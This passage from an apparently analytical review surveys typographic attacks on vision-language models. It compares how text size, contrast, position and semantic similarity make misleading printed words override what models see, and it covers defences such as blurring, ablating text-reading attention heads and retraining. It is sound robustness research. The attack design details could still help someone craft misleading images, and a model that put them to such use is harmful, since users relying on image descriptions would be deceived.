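Neither a similar nor a random class name changed MiniGPT4-2's accuracy much, possibly because the model reads text badly, and it was also poor at the task without any text. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP lost many points even when the word was a random class. GPT-4V lost five times as much with a similar class as with a random one. Qraitem and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4V's better reasoning, which would let it dismiss a word that makes no sense. The numbers would be the same if written text simply influenced GPT-4V less in general.

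The first premise is hard to dispute, since models confuse similar classes even without any text. The second is too narrow, because the web-artifact study found words that add support for answers they don't name. The fourth is true of CLIP by design, but an assistant answering an open question may mention both the dog and the sign.

The argument's third premise is open to attack, because an implausible word may add more support by being unambiguous. A sign reading "wolf" above a husky could be the dog's name, a brand of dog food or a loose description of the breed, so a model can accept the word and still answer "husky". "Taxi" doesn't fit the picture in any of these ways, so if a model uses the word at all, it supports only one answer. In OpenAI's early tests, adding the word "trash" led the model to classify nearly all the photographs as a waste container, though probably few of them resembled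 one.

Wang and colleagues' results confirm that words differ in strength. Averaged over all the photographs, some words drew CLIP to their own class less than 5% of the time and others more than 20%. But similarity mattered more than the strength of the individual word, at least for CLIP. Giving the strongest words to the photographs that CLIP classified most confidently worked about as well as random pairing, and much worse than choosing similar words. When each word could appear up to ten times, the strong words gained more than the similar ones but didn't catch up.

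For newer assistants, the accuracy figures in *QuISE* allow a rough comparison between two datasets. SCAM's handwritten words are unrelated to the objects, while the other set uses the kind of text that Qraitem and colleagues had models generate. The defence replaces the text with irrelevant words, so the resulting gain in accuracy roughly indicates how many errors the original text caused.

| Correct answers (%) | SCAM, as attacked | SCAM, defended | Model-chosen text, as attacked | Model-chosen text, defended |
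|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 99.7 | 54.8 | 76.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 98.7 | 11.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 98.6 | 17.1 | 63.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 95.6 | 4.5 | 39.2 |

GPT-4.1-mini almost never follows an unrelated word, yet replacing the model-chosen text recovers 22 points. The other three models gain 35 to 47 points, compared with 6 to 17 on SCAM. A model that scores nearly 100% on unrelated words can therefore still be easy to mislead with better-chosen ones. The two sets also differ in difficulty, because telling one car model or pet breed from another is harder than recognising a clock. Any wrong word is more likely to mislead a model on a hard question, where the right answer has a smaller lead, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the words themselves.

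## Whether legibility explains the effect of visual properties

When two misleading words have the same size and contrast, the one closer in meaning to the pictured object usually misleads a model more often. Meaning therefore matters once the model has read the word. Size, contrast and opacity may matter only before that point, by determining whether the model can read the word at all. The argument runs as follows:

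1. A model can follow a written word only if it can read it.
2. Size, contrast and opacity determine whether the model can read the word.
3. Once the model can read the word easily, making it larger or clearer adds little.
4. Visual properties therefore act as a gate, and the word's meaning decides how often a word that gets through the gate wins.

If legibility explains the effect of text size, a reading test alone would show how large a label must be to mislead a model. The eye exam Vohra and Xu gave seven current models would then also show the size at which words start to affect those models' answers.

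### Whether a model has to read a word to follow it

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, printed wrong class names at random places on photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used text-detection software to find the words, then blurred only the words. Five CLIP models named the object correctly on 46.7% to 61.9% of the pictures with sharp words and 68.5% to 80.8% of those with blurred words. Blurring restored 79% to 90% of the accuracy each model lost to the words.

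This supports the first premise, but blurring a word also makes it stand out less, which may explain some of the recovery.

Models can also read a word partially. İncidelen and colleagues found that models sometimes made out a few letters of the softly shaded text in their two-layer images and filled in the rest with likely letters. A model that makes out only "wo" and "f" may still call a husky a wolf, although a strict transcription test would count the word as unread. The premise that a model must read text to be influenced by it can therefore be relied on only if "read" includes partial reading, in which case the text's influence can grow gradually with legibility.

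However, a model can read a word in an image without basing its answer on it. Hufe and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last-layer features of CLIP models to identify which of the 100 class names was written on the picture. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time for every model, yet the models themselves still named the pictured object about half the time.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports the same point for an assistant, LLaVA-1.5. The model lost 42.3 points on TypoD, but only 18.2 when the researchers had it describe the picture's visual details in two steps before answering, and 13.9 when they also told it not to let the printed text affect it. The printed words were equally legible each time, so about two thirds of the loss depended on the prompt.

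### Whether size and contrast work through reading

A threshold below which a model cannot read the text would produce abrupt breaks like those in the size data, such as LLaVA-1.5's between 6 and 9 pixels. Ide and colleagues found such a threshold for contrast in their single-word test.

The two results come from different experiments, though. Cheng and colleagues did not report whether LLaVA-1.5 could transcribe their words at each size, and Ide and colleagues did not put their single words on photographs. It is therefore plausible but unconfirmed that the break at 6 to 9 pixels is where LLaVA-1.5 starts to read.

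The contrast a model needs to read text depends on the font size, so an experiment on opacity may find that fairly faint words still affect the model's answers if the letters are large but not if they are small.

İncidelen and colleagues' images pose a harder problem because a word's legibility may depend on what else stands out. The models hardly ever read the whole shaded text until the researchers shrank the images to 64 pixels, which removed the sharp outlines. At the larger size, telling the models to ignore the outlined letters and attend only to the shading didn't help, and some models responded by inventing a second text.

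The shaded letters were smaller in the 64-pixel versions, so size can't explain the improvement. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that models may favour sharp detail when sharp and soft letters occur together. If so, a model can fail to read a word because it attends to something else in the image, and legibility doesn't depend on the word alone. However, the researchers didn't test either layer on its own, so the models might have missed the soft shading at 512 pixels even without the outlines.

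Legibility doesn't explain the effect of a word's position well. Moving a word leaves its letters unchanged, yet LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TypoD depended on where the word was. Legibility could explain this only if the move changed the background behind the letters, or if cropping removed some of the words.

### Whether readable words gain from more size or contrast

The evidence for the third premise is the most mixed. In Lee and colleagues' study of AI-image detectors, the effect of opacity levelled off, as the premise implies, but larger type kept adding a few points, possibly only because it covered more of the picture.

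In SCAM, the contrastive models' average accuracy keeps falling as the sticky notes get larger. This trend would count against the premise only if it also held among notes that the models can read, and many of the smaller notes may be hard for them to read. If a note is 45 pixels wide in the encoder's input, the letters of a four-letter word on it can be at most about 11 pixels wide. As with opacity, average accuracy would fall smoothly even if every model switched its answer abruptly on every photograph, because the threshold differs between photographs.

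Ide and colleagues' experiment with recoloured sentences is better evidence that salience matters among readable words. All the words were clearly visible, yet recolouring some of them shifted the judgments of Qwen2-VL and IDEFICS2. But some of the shift may come from the meaning of the colours. The pictures also contained no scene, so the results only show words competing with other words.

Legibility more easily explains the result of the test with a black decoy word. IDEFICS2 copied the decoy more often when the competing text was in the palest greys, possibly because that text had become too faint to read.

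Legibility explains the steep part of the size and opacity curves well. It is less clear whether legibility also explains the smaller changes after that, because nobody has shown that the words were already fully readable when those changes began.

### Comparing the factors within a study

The fairest comparison of size, opacity, colour and position comes from a single study, where the models, pictures and questions are the same. Lee and colleagues tested three of these factors on the same 200 pictures and two detectors. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest average success rates.

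| Range of success rates (points) | All levels | Without the lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 22 | 10 |
| Font size | 14 | 4 |
| Position | 4 | no lowest level |

Font size would have had the widest range if Lee and colleagues had started their opacity test at 0.20, as Cheng and colleagues did in TypoD, instead of at 0.05.

Averaging over the two detectors also narrowed the position range, because different positions worked best for each detector. It hardly narrowed the ranges for size and opacity, because each of these affected both detectors in the same direction.

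For LLaVA-1.5, TypoD allows the same comparison across four factors and four tasks:

| Range of LLaVA-1.5's accuracy (points) | Objects | Colours | Counting | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font size | 41 | 23 | 38 | 39 |
| Opacity | 58 | 10 | 31 | 30 |
| Text colour | 21 | 7 | 17 | 16 |
| Position | 24 | 28 | 9 | 15 |

For LLaVA-1.5, size has the widest range on counting questions, followed by opacity, text colour and position. Opacity has the widest range on questions about objects, and position has the widest range on questions about an object's colour. InstructBLIP's order on all three tasks matches LLaVA-1.5's order on counting, so the ranking depends on the model as well as the task.

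These ranges depend heavily on which levels the researchers chose. A word with zero font size or zero opacity is absent, so if both tests started from zero and ended with the same opaque, 15-pixel word, each would measure the whole effect of adding that word, and their ranges would be equal. On objects, LLaVA-1.5's total loss was about 58 points in both tests. The opacity range is wider only because the faintest word caused almost no loss, while the smallest word already caused a loss of 17 points.

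The choice of sizes to test matters even more when a model has a reading threshold. If a model starts to read at 8 pixels, a test from 3 to 15 pixels will show a large effect of size, but one from 12 to 24 pixels may show almost none. Colour and position have no natural zero, and a test with 23 colours or 16 positions has more chances of including an extreme result than a test with five sizes.

There is also no common unit for comparing a change in font size with a change in opacity. A ranking of these properties would hold outside these experiments only if the tested levels reflected how much real text varies in size, contrast and position.

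### Attention capture as a rival explanation

Cheng and colleagues argue that typographic attacks work because the added text draws the vision encoder's attention away from the rest of the picture. If so, making a word larger or bolder could keep increasing its influence after it is already readable, because the word would take up more of the model's attention.

Cheng and colleagues' own results count against the strongest version of this explanation, in which the text leaves the model with too little information about the object. They gave CLIP extra captions that mentioned both the object and the printed word, such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". On 500 ImageNet photographs with a wrong class name printed on them, these captions improved the results by 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one, so CLIP's features must still have contained information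 about the object. The results are compatible with a milder version, in which the word only has too much weight in the summary of the image.

Two studies have traced how that weight arises. CLIP's vision encoder processes the patches and an extra position, the class token, which gathers information from the patches and becomes the summary that CLIP compares with captions. Each attention head divides its attention among all the positions and copies information from each in proportion. Both studies looked for the heads that copy the written word into the class token.

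#### How Dyslexify found the heads

Hufe and colleagues trained classifiers on the class token at every layer. The classifiers' accuracy at naming the pictured object rose gradually across the layers, while their accuracy at naming the written word stayed low in the early layers and then jumped in the second half of the network.

To find the heads behind the jump, the researchers printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally had little text in them. They scored each head by the share of its attention to the patches that went to the printed area:

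text score = attention to the text patches ÷ attention to all patches

A few heads scored far above the rest, all in the second half of the network. A head that always favours the bottom of a picture would also score highly on this test, so the score alone isn't enough to select heads. The researchers went through the heads from highest score to lowest and selected a head only if switching it off raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words at random positions. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one point or when ten heads in a row hadn't helped. This selected between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads in each model, with 8 of 144 in the smallest.

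Switching off these heads raised accuracy on three sets of photographed notes by between 9 and 31 points, depending on the model and the set. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures changed by less than one point. But the models also became worse at recognising written words, by 9 to 31 points on a standard test. The smallest model's score fell from 55.5% to 25.0% on the easier version of that test.

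The same heads therefore help CLIP read and let the word mislead it. Removing them reduces both, so the result can't show whether legibility or attention capture explains the effect.

Two further results fit attention capture better. When the researchers forced the chosen heads to attend more to the class token itself and less to the patches, the written word became less likely to determine the answer. The reverse change made it more likely to do so. The word's influence thus changed by degrees while the picture stayed the same.

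They also found that the head with the highest text score in the smallest model attended more to the patches when a picture contained text. Some ordinary photographs that triggered it turned out to have watermarks or copyright tags. Nobody has reported whether such heads attend more to a large readable word than to a small readable one. Attention capture can explain the effect of size only if they do.

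#### The concept-localisation study

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, looked for the heads in a different way. A head's output is a list of numbers, and a feature such as "there is writing here" should correspond to some direction in the space of such lists. Instead of training a model to find these directions, they drew a large number at random for each head in the last fifth of the network, expecting some to line up with written text. For each direction they calculated how much each patch contributed:

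contribution = attention to the patch × (the patch's value along the direction − the head's output along the direction)

They then compared the average positive contribution of the text patches with that of the other patches, which gave each head a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means the head has no preference for text. They selected heads that scored well above the others in the same layer. The search used 1,280 pictures with text added in the margins and took less than a minute of computing.

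They switched the heads off by making the class token attend only to itself in each one. The results in the table are averages over five CLIP models. The last set contains 5,000 ImageNet pictures to which an image editor added a wrong class name, for example as a neon sign, speech balloon or watermark.

| Average over five CLIP models (%) | Names the object, before | Names the object, after | Names the written word, before | Names the written word, after |
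|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 55.1 | 71.7 | 38.0 | 17.4 |
| Materzyńska's photographs | 51.3 | 78.7 | 47.5 | 20.9 |
| PAINT photographs | 54.8 | 74.7 | 38.2 | 16.5 |
| Edited ImageNet pictures | 57.7 | 77.0 | 34.0 | 10.1 |

The share of pictures on which the models chose the written word fell by more than half on every set, and average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about half a point. A few heads accounted for much of the effect. In one of the larger models, switching off four heads lowered the share on RTA-100 from 42.0% to 27.1%, and switching off 15 lowered it to about 15%. Where the model still chose the written word, the word must have reached the summary by other routes, or through heads that the method missed.

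The results for assistants were much weaker. Liu and colleagues switched off the heads they had identified in the vision encoders of seven Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 models, then asked questions that required the models to ignore text in the picture. Accuracy rose by 0.0 to 1.7 points, for example from 70.1% to 71.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

This is probably because an assistant's language model receives the features of all the patches rather than one summary, so the text can still reach it when those heads are off. Hufe and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Many assistants' encoders also lack a class token, and Liu and colleagues used the first patch instead, which may have led them to the wrong heads. The best evidence for a specific route comes from CLIP, and there is little evidence so far that the same few heads determine an assistant's answers.

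### Measuring reading and following on the same image

Separating legibility from salience requires knowing, for each picture, whether the model could read the word and whether its answer followed the word. No published study found so far reports both for the same photographs at different text sizes and contrasts.

The experimenter could use the same kind of photographs as in the proposed language experiment, 200 objects beside blank notes, but write each wrong name in five sizes and four levels of contrast. The experimenter would again ask the model to transcribe the note in a separate conversation, because asking both questions together would draw the model's attention to the word before it answered, or let its first answer influence the second.

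The useful figure is the text-following rate among words the model transcribed correctly. The overall rate isn't enough, as the invented numbers below show. In this example, the model never follows a word it can't transcribe.

| Of 200 photographs | Small word | Medium word | Large word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed correctly | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Followed, if only legibility matters | 12 | 48 | 60 |
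| As a share of transcribed words | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Followed, if size also adds salience | 8 | 56 | 100 |
| As a share of transcribed words | 20% | 35% | 50% |

In both cases the model follows large words far more often than small ones. Only comparing how often it follows the large and small words it transcribed shows whether size still matters once the model can read a word.

The 40 small words that the model can read may be unusual, perhaps because they are short or appear in sharp photographs. Comparing them with all 200 large words would mix the effect of size with the effect of these differences, so the experimenter should compare the small and large versions of the same 40 photographs.

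A second set of notes with made-up words, such as "blicket", would show whether larger writing lowers accuracy even when it names nothing. If it did, the writing itself would be causing the model to lose information about the object, as attention capture predicts. If only real words lowered accuracy, and did so equally at every readable size, the legibility argument would be much stronger.

Transcription can overestimate or underestimate how much a model reads. A request to transcribe directs the model to the note, so the model may read a word that it wouldn't have processed while answering a question about the object. A strict score, on the other hand, misses partial reading. The experimenter should therefore record how many letters the model gets right as well as whether the whole word is correct. Contrastive models can't transcribe, so the experimenter would have to use a substitute, such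 as having them choose between captions that quote different words.

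## Which factors matter in ordinary photographs

Researchers deliberately added nearly all the misleading words described so far to pictures to test whether a model would follow them. Most photographs that people show an assistant contain no such words. In an ordinary image, the writing serves a normal purpose, such as naming a shop, pricing a product, directing traffic or captioning a dish.

Many ordinary photographs contain writing. *Visual Question Answering (VQA) on Images with Superimposed Text* (Kodali and Berleant, 2023) cites an estimate that about half of the real images in datasets contain text. For SIGNPOST-Bench, Li and colleagues ran text-detection software, set to read English, on 7,533 web photographs and found usable writing in 23% of them.

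In an ordinary image, the text usually agrees with the scene. A bottle labelled "milk" nearly always contains milk, so a model that relies on the label is nearly always right. Every handwritten note in SCAM contradicts the object beside it, so a model that ignored all writing would not score any worse. SCAM results therefore show how a model resolves a conflict between text and object, but not how often such conflicts occur in ordinary photographs. Conflicts can also arise by accident, as with the signs in Holland, Michigan, or when someone keeps screws in an old jam jar.

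Ordinary questions also rarely offer the written word as one of two answers. Someone who photographs the jar will probably ask what is in it, without suggesting "jam".

Finally, the size, position and wording of text in ordinary photographs are related. A shop's name is usually large and above the door because the owner wants passers-by to read it, while the small print on a poster in the window may concern an event in another town. If a model relied more on the name than on the poster, the reason could be the height of the letters, their position or the fact that a shop's name is better evidence of what the shop is. Unaltered photographs alone can't separate these explanations, so researchers have to change the size, position or wording themselves.

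### Street signs with new wording

SIGNPOST-Bench comes closest to a test on ordinary images, because Li and colleagues started with photographs of real signs and changed only the wording. Of the 5,111 photographs, 2,337 came from Google Street View, 1,131 from its Chinese counterpart Baidu, and 1,643 from two web collections, IM2GPS3K and YFCC4K. A Gemini model picked up to three signs in each photograph and wrote replacement text of about the same length. An image editor then produced four altered versions of each, for example by changing a sign from "Lonsdale St" to "Rue de Rivoli".

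The 20 models had to reply with only coordinates and had no option to refuse. The table uses the same closeness score as before, where a guess about 138 kilometres off earns 50%. Each figure is an average over the 20 models and the four collections.

| Version of the photograph | Average score (%) | Change in mean error from the version without text |
|---|---|---|
| Original signs | 47.1 | not reported |
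| Text removed | 37.7 | baseline |
| Compatible text (suits the true region) | 44.4 | 379 km smaller |
| Unrelated text | 30.7 | 959 km larger |
| Conflicting text (names a place on another continent) | 29.9 | 1,577 km larger |

Removing the original text lowered the average score by 9.4 points, and every model did worse. On the Google street views alone, though, Qwen3-VL-Plus and one of the Moonshot models scored slightly higher with the text removed.

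Compatible text recovered about 70% of the loss. This suggests that much of the value of the original signs came from clues that many local signs share, such as their language, rather than from exact names. However, the model that wrote the replacements usually had the true location, so it could add clues that the original sign lacked. Compatible text outperformed the original in 20 of the 80 combinations of model and collection.

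The edits were reasonably convincing. Reviewers checked 120 edited pictures and could read the new text fully in 87.5% of them and partly in the rest. They rated its naturalness 4.0 out of 5 on average. The unrelated signs also changed script, so the table doesn't cleanly separate the effects of irrelevant wording and a different script.

#### What the original sign contributed

Li and colleagues sorted the photographs by how precisely their original text identifies a place. Portable text, such as a global brand or a generic warning, could appear almost anywhere. Regional text, such as a local script or a common transit label, points to a language or culture. Place-specific text includes street names, addresses and postal codes. The last two columns of the table split the total loss into two steps.

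| Original text | Share of photographs (%) | Original score | Text removed | Conflicting text | Points lost by removing the text | Further points lost to the false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 6.8 | 45.25 | 41.01 | 33.95 | 4.24 | 7.06 |
| Regional | 75.3 | 47.32 | 38.44 | 30.09 | 8.88 | 8.35 |
| Place-specific | 17.9 | 59.65 | 45.36 | 34.51 | 14.29 | 10.85 |

The total loss, as a share of the original score, rises from 25.0% for portable text to 36.4% for regional text and 42.2% for place-specific text. Li and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable where the original text is more specific, but most of the rise comes from losing a useful clue. The total loss is 13.8 points larger for place-specific than for portable text, and the lost clue accounts for 10 of those points. The false text itself did only somewhat more damage, lowering the score of the text-free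 picture by 17% where the original text was portable and 24% where it named a place.

#### A large effect on a minority of photographs

A conflicting sign usually had little effect on where a model placed a photograph. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it moved the guess 563 kilometres closer to the named place on average, but the median movement was about 10 metres. The median was below 30 kilometres for 16 of the 20 models, whose averages ranged from 343 to 1,477 kilometres. These models gave nearly the same answer for most photographs but guessed another continent for some. When one street sign read "Rue de Rivoli", Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed Paris, nearly 17,000 kilometres from the true location, instead of a place 41 kilometres from it.

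The share of guesses within 50 kilometres of the false place ranged from 6.5% to 20.1% across models, but the kind of photograph mattered at least as much as the model. Averaged over the 20 models, the share was about 27% on YFCC4K, 14% on IM2GPS3K and under 6% on each set of street views. Web photographs may contain fewer other clues to the place, or their signs may fill more of the frame. Li and colleagues don't break down any result by the size, contrast or position of the text, so it is unclear whether either explanation is right.

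These shares cover only photographs whose false text could be matched to a point on a map. Li and colleagues report 1,732 such photographs, but the published percentages fit totals of 188, 185, 181 and 160 in the four collections, or 714 altogether. With so few photographs, differences of a few percentage points between models may be due to chance.

A model that is better at the task isn't necessarily harder to mislead. With the original signs, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 42.8% and the 30-billion version scored 38.9%. With conflicting signs, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, 25.5% against 29.0%.

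#### Noticing the conflict

Li and colleagues also tested whether two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, could recognise the conflicts. When asked for the visual evidence, the textual evidence and whether the two agreed, Gemini reported a conflict in 14.2% of the altered photographs and GPT-4o mini in 32.8%. Warning the models about such conflicts in the prompt raised Gemini's rate to 49.0% but lowered GPT-4o mini's to 19.3%.

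Better conflict detection did not lead to more accurate locations. With the warning, Gemini's score fell from 38.3% to 37.3%, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 15.1% to 18.7% although it reported fewer conflicts. In a further test, the researchers asked for the country and told the models to start from the visual scene alone. Gemini still followed the false text in 37.7% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 56.8%.

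#### How often signs would have to be false

The five versions make it possible to estimate when a model would do better to ignore signs altogether. Compared with a photograph without text, the original signs add 9.4 points and conflicting signs subtract 7.8. If a share *c* of photographs had conflicting signs, using the text would change the average score by

(1 − c) × 9.4 − c × 7.8 points.

This stays positive until c reaches 9.4 ÷ (9.4 + 7.8), or about 55%. However, the score gives almost no credit beyond 1,000 kilometres, so a guess on the wrong continent scores much like one in a neighbouring country. Mean error counts the full distance, and if compatible text stands in for the original signs, the break-even share on that measure is 379 ÷ (379 + 1,577), or about 19%.

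In ordinary use, far fewer than one photograph in five should contain a false sign, so using the text is the better policy for this task. A model that learned to ignore text would do better on photographs where it conflicts with the scene but worse on nearly all the others.

### When to read the text and when to ignore it

Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, built RIO-Bench to test both sides of this trade-off on the same photograph. They started with TextVQA, a set of everyday photographs with questions about the writing in them. The photographs come from a larger collection that lists the objects in each, so the researchers could add a question about an object. They asked both questions with and without misleading text added to the photograph by software. The test set has 3,166 photographs.

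The object question asks which of four objects is in the picture, and the misleading word is always one of the three wrong options. In a tree of categories, the closest wrong option shares its immediate category with the right answer, and the most distant shares only a broad one. For the text question, a language model wrote the misleading text, a short phrase of the same kind as the right answer that contradicts it, such as "11:00" when the clock in the picture shows 1:30.

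The photographs are ordinary, but the misleading words were added to them. For the object questions, software printed the words in one font, 24 to 32 pixels high, in one of eight bright colours and at a random place clear of the existing writing. The table shows the results for six open models. The last column averages two distances between the added phrase and the text that the model needs to read.

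| Correct answers (%) | Object, nothing added | Object, distant word added | Object, similar word added | Text, nothing added | Text, contradictory phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.5 | 75.9 | 71.5 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 92.5 | 70.2 | 66.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96.9 | 71.5 | 58.0 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.1 | 76.8 | 66.2 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 95.5 | 63.4 | 53.3 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
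| SmolVLM 2B | 92.1 | 56.0 | 44.9 | 72.3 | 66.3 |

The first column is the best guide to ordinary use. These photographs contain a lot of writing, yet every model named the object correctly more than 92% of the time. The native text rarely named one of the wrong options, which is also true of most text that people photograph.

Words close in meaning to the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of nine points more than words with distant meanings. The answer list included all three wrong options whichever word was in the picture, so it can't explain the gap. The gap was about four points for the two LLaVA models and 13.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. Similarity in meaning therefore matters in cluttered everyday scenes too, at least for overlaid words.

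The added phrases did less harm on text questions, lowering scores by six points on average. Their distance from the text that held the answer hardly mattered either. Phrases at a middle distance lowered scores by 0.5 to 2.9 points more than phrases far away. Waseda and colleagues left out the nearest positions because even people might not know which text the question meant, so the test doesn't show the effect of a misleading phrase right beside the true one.

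#### Without a list of options

RIO-Bench also has an open version of the object question, "What objects can be seen in the image?", which is closer to what people ask. Waseda and colleagues find the five category names closest to the model's reply, then add a point if the right object is among them and subtract a point if the written word is. With a distant word added, scores fell by between 7 points for the larger LLaVA model and 38 for Llama 3.2 Vision. A misleading word can therefore affect these models even when it isn't one of the answer options.

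The fall in score overstates how many answers changed, because an answer that changes from the right object to the written word goes from plus one to minus one. The measure is also unreliable for similar words. If the picture shows a bus and the added word is "truck", a correct answer may lose its point because "truck" is one of the five names closest to "bus". With similar words, a version of Qwen2.5-VL that the researchers retrained to resist added words answered 99.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but its open score was 44.2, against 59.3 with distant words.

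#### Training a model to choose

Waseda and colleagues retrained the models in two ways, using 16,000 examples each time. Training only on object questions with misleading words taught the models to ignore writing. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 rose from 68.3% to 97.6% on those questions, but its accuracy on ordinary text questions fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. When the training mixed object and text questions, both with misleading text, it scored 97.0% on the object questions and 53.2% on the text questions. The same model can evidently learn to use writing for some questions and ignore it for others.

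Waseda and colleagues conclude that the language model mainly determines how an assistant chooses between object and text. When they retrained only the language model of the smaller LLaVA, accuracy on object questions with misleading words reached 97.8%, almost the same as when they retrained the whole system. Retraining only the vision encoder gave 83.8%, and for Qwen2.5-VL it left accuracy slightly lower than before.

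The improvement partly carried over to other pictures. On TypoD, the mixed training raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 73.9% to 98.0% on pictures with misleading words, and the model also did better on pictures without them. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 gained 29 points on pictures with misleading words but lost almost nine on those without.

### Captions under dishes and marks on scans

In an early test, Hwang, Head and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images*, gave GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images, a grid of 12 photographs of home-cooked dishes, each with its name printed underneath. With the true names, the descriptions were nearly all excellent. When the researchers replaced the names with wrong ones, GPT-4V described a steak with blue cheese butter, now captioned "Chicken Noodle Soup", as a bowl with "a dark broth and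 a dollop of cream".

Without captions, GPT-4V described the dish as a seared steak with butter, so it could recognise the food. The wrong captions didn't cover any of the food, but they affected all 12 descriptions, both when the researchers asked for alt text (a short description for people who can't see the image) and when they asked for a longer one. The false name also affected other details, as the butter on the steak apparently became the cream in the soup. GPT-4V still rejected the false caption when the researchers asked whether the labels were correct.

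This was a single informal experiment on a model that is now three years old, but the situation is realistic. Someone who asks for a description of a captioned figure normally wants the model to use the captions, and nothing in the request suggests that the captions might be wrong. The same study also includes an ordinary case of smaller text being harder to read. GPT-4V copied recipe names correctly from a picture of a table, but when given a screenshot of the full page, it changed "Eggless Red Velvet Cake" to "Egg Fried Rice" in one description.

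Medical images often contain text and marks, such as patient identifiers, dates or arrows. Kodali and Berleant tested whether added text disturbs a model that answers questions about such images. They trained the model on clean images and tested it on images with and without added text. Its BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with the correct one, was 0.56 for single words in both cases. When the training images had added text too, the scores for two- and three-word phrases fell by 0.01.

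Kodali and Berleant's finding that annotation is mostly harmless is weak evidence about today's assistants, because the added text wasn't designed to contradict the image and the model's image component had been trained to recognise objects, so it probably could not read. They warn that a large amount of text, heavy fonts or text over important parts of an image would do more damage, but they did not test any of these.

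A more recent concern is that writing on medical images makes questions too easy. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical collections for clues that lead to the right answer without the intended medical finding. They found 65 questions whose images contained text that could reveal the answer or strongly narrow it down, and 856 strong candidates where marks such as arrows might give a similar hint. They also edited such marks out of 200 images to make matched pairs. Some marks are legitimate, since an arrow may define what the question is about.

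Visible text reveals the answer in under 1% of these questions, so it can't account for much of a model's score. But the models relied surprisingly little on the images in general, averaging 62.6% accuracy with the image and 54.0% without it across 13 configurations of open models. A high score on annotated medical images is therefore weak evidence that a model would detect a wrong annotation.

### Which properties have evidence from ordinary photographs

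The amount of evidence for the six text properties varies widely outside tests designed to deceive models. The table separates text that belongs to the scene from text that researchers added for a test.

| Property | Writing that belongs to the scene | Added writing |
|---|---|---|
| Size | no controlled test found | overlays of several sizes; area of staged sticky notes |
| Contrast, opacity and colour | no controlled test found | overlays only |
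| Position | no controlled test found | overlays on a grid; distance from the relevant text in RIO-Bench |
| Handwriting or print | no controlled test found | staged notes and typed copies of them |
| Language and script | mixed with meaning in SIGNPOST-Bench | no test that isolates it |
| Plausibility | compatible, unrelated and conflicting signs in SIGNPOST-Bench | similar and distant words in RIO-Bench and other studies |

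The evidence is strongest for the text's meaning, because a researcher can change a sign's wording without moving the sign. But SIGNPOST-Bench covers only one kind of question, and its conflicting signs all name places on another continent. A sign for a town 100 kilometres away would be more plausible and might mislead models more often, or it might cause smaller errors.

Text varies less in appearance in SIGNPOST-Bench than in the world, because the model that picked the signs had instructions to skip tiny and illegible text. The benchmark's results therefore apply to writing that a model can probably read. RIO-Bench randomly varied the size, colour and position of the words in its object questions, but only to add variety, and Waseda and colleagues don't report results for each property.

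Size is the visual property most likely to matter in ordinary photographs, because phone pictures often contain writing that becomes too small for the model to read when a service resizes them. It is an open question whether a large shop sign influences an answer more than a smaller, equally readable one.

The opacity tests apply less directly to ordinary photographs. Few signs are translucent, and their makers usually choose colours that stand out. When writing is hard to see, the cause is more often glare, shadow, blur or wear, which, unlike a change in opacity, don't affect every letter evenly. The results for faint overlays therefore support only a general expectation that writing has less influence when it is harder to read.

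Overlays differ most from ordinary writing in their position. A museum caption describes the object beside it, but the words that Cheng and colleagues printed in their grid did not belong to anything in the scene.

Differences between models add to the uncertainty. The newest GPT model in SIGNPOST-Bench is GPT-5.4, and RIO-Bench's six models have at most 13 billion parameters. Neither study tested the GPT-6 models from the eye exam.

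Li and colleagues' data could answer part of the question about size without new photographs. They recorded the region that each sign occupies, so anyone who rebuilds the pictures could measure the height of the lettering in patches. They could then compare, across heights, how much further the model's guess moves towards the false place with conflicting text than with the text removed. Larger signs may also carry different kinds of wording, so the comparison should stay within one kind, such as street names, and within one collection.
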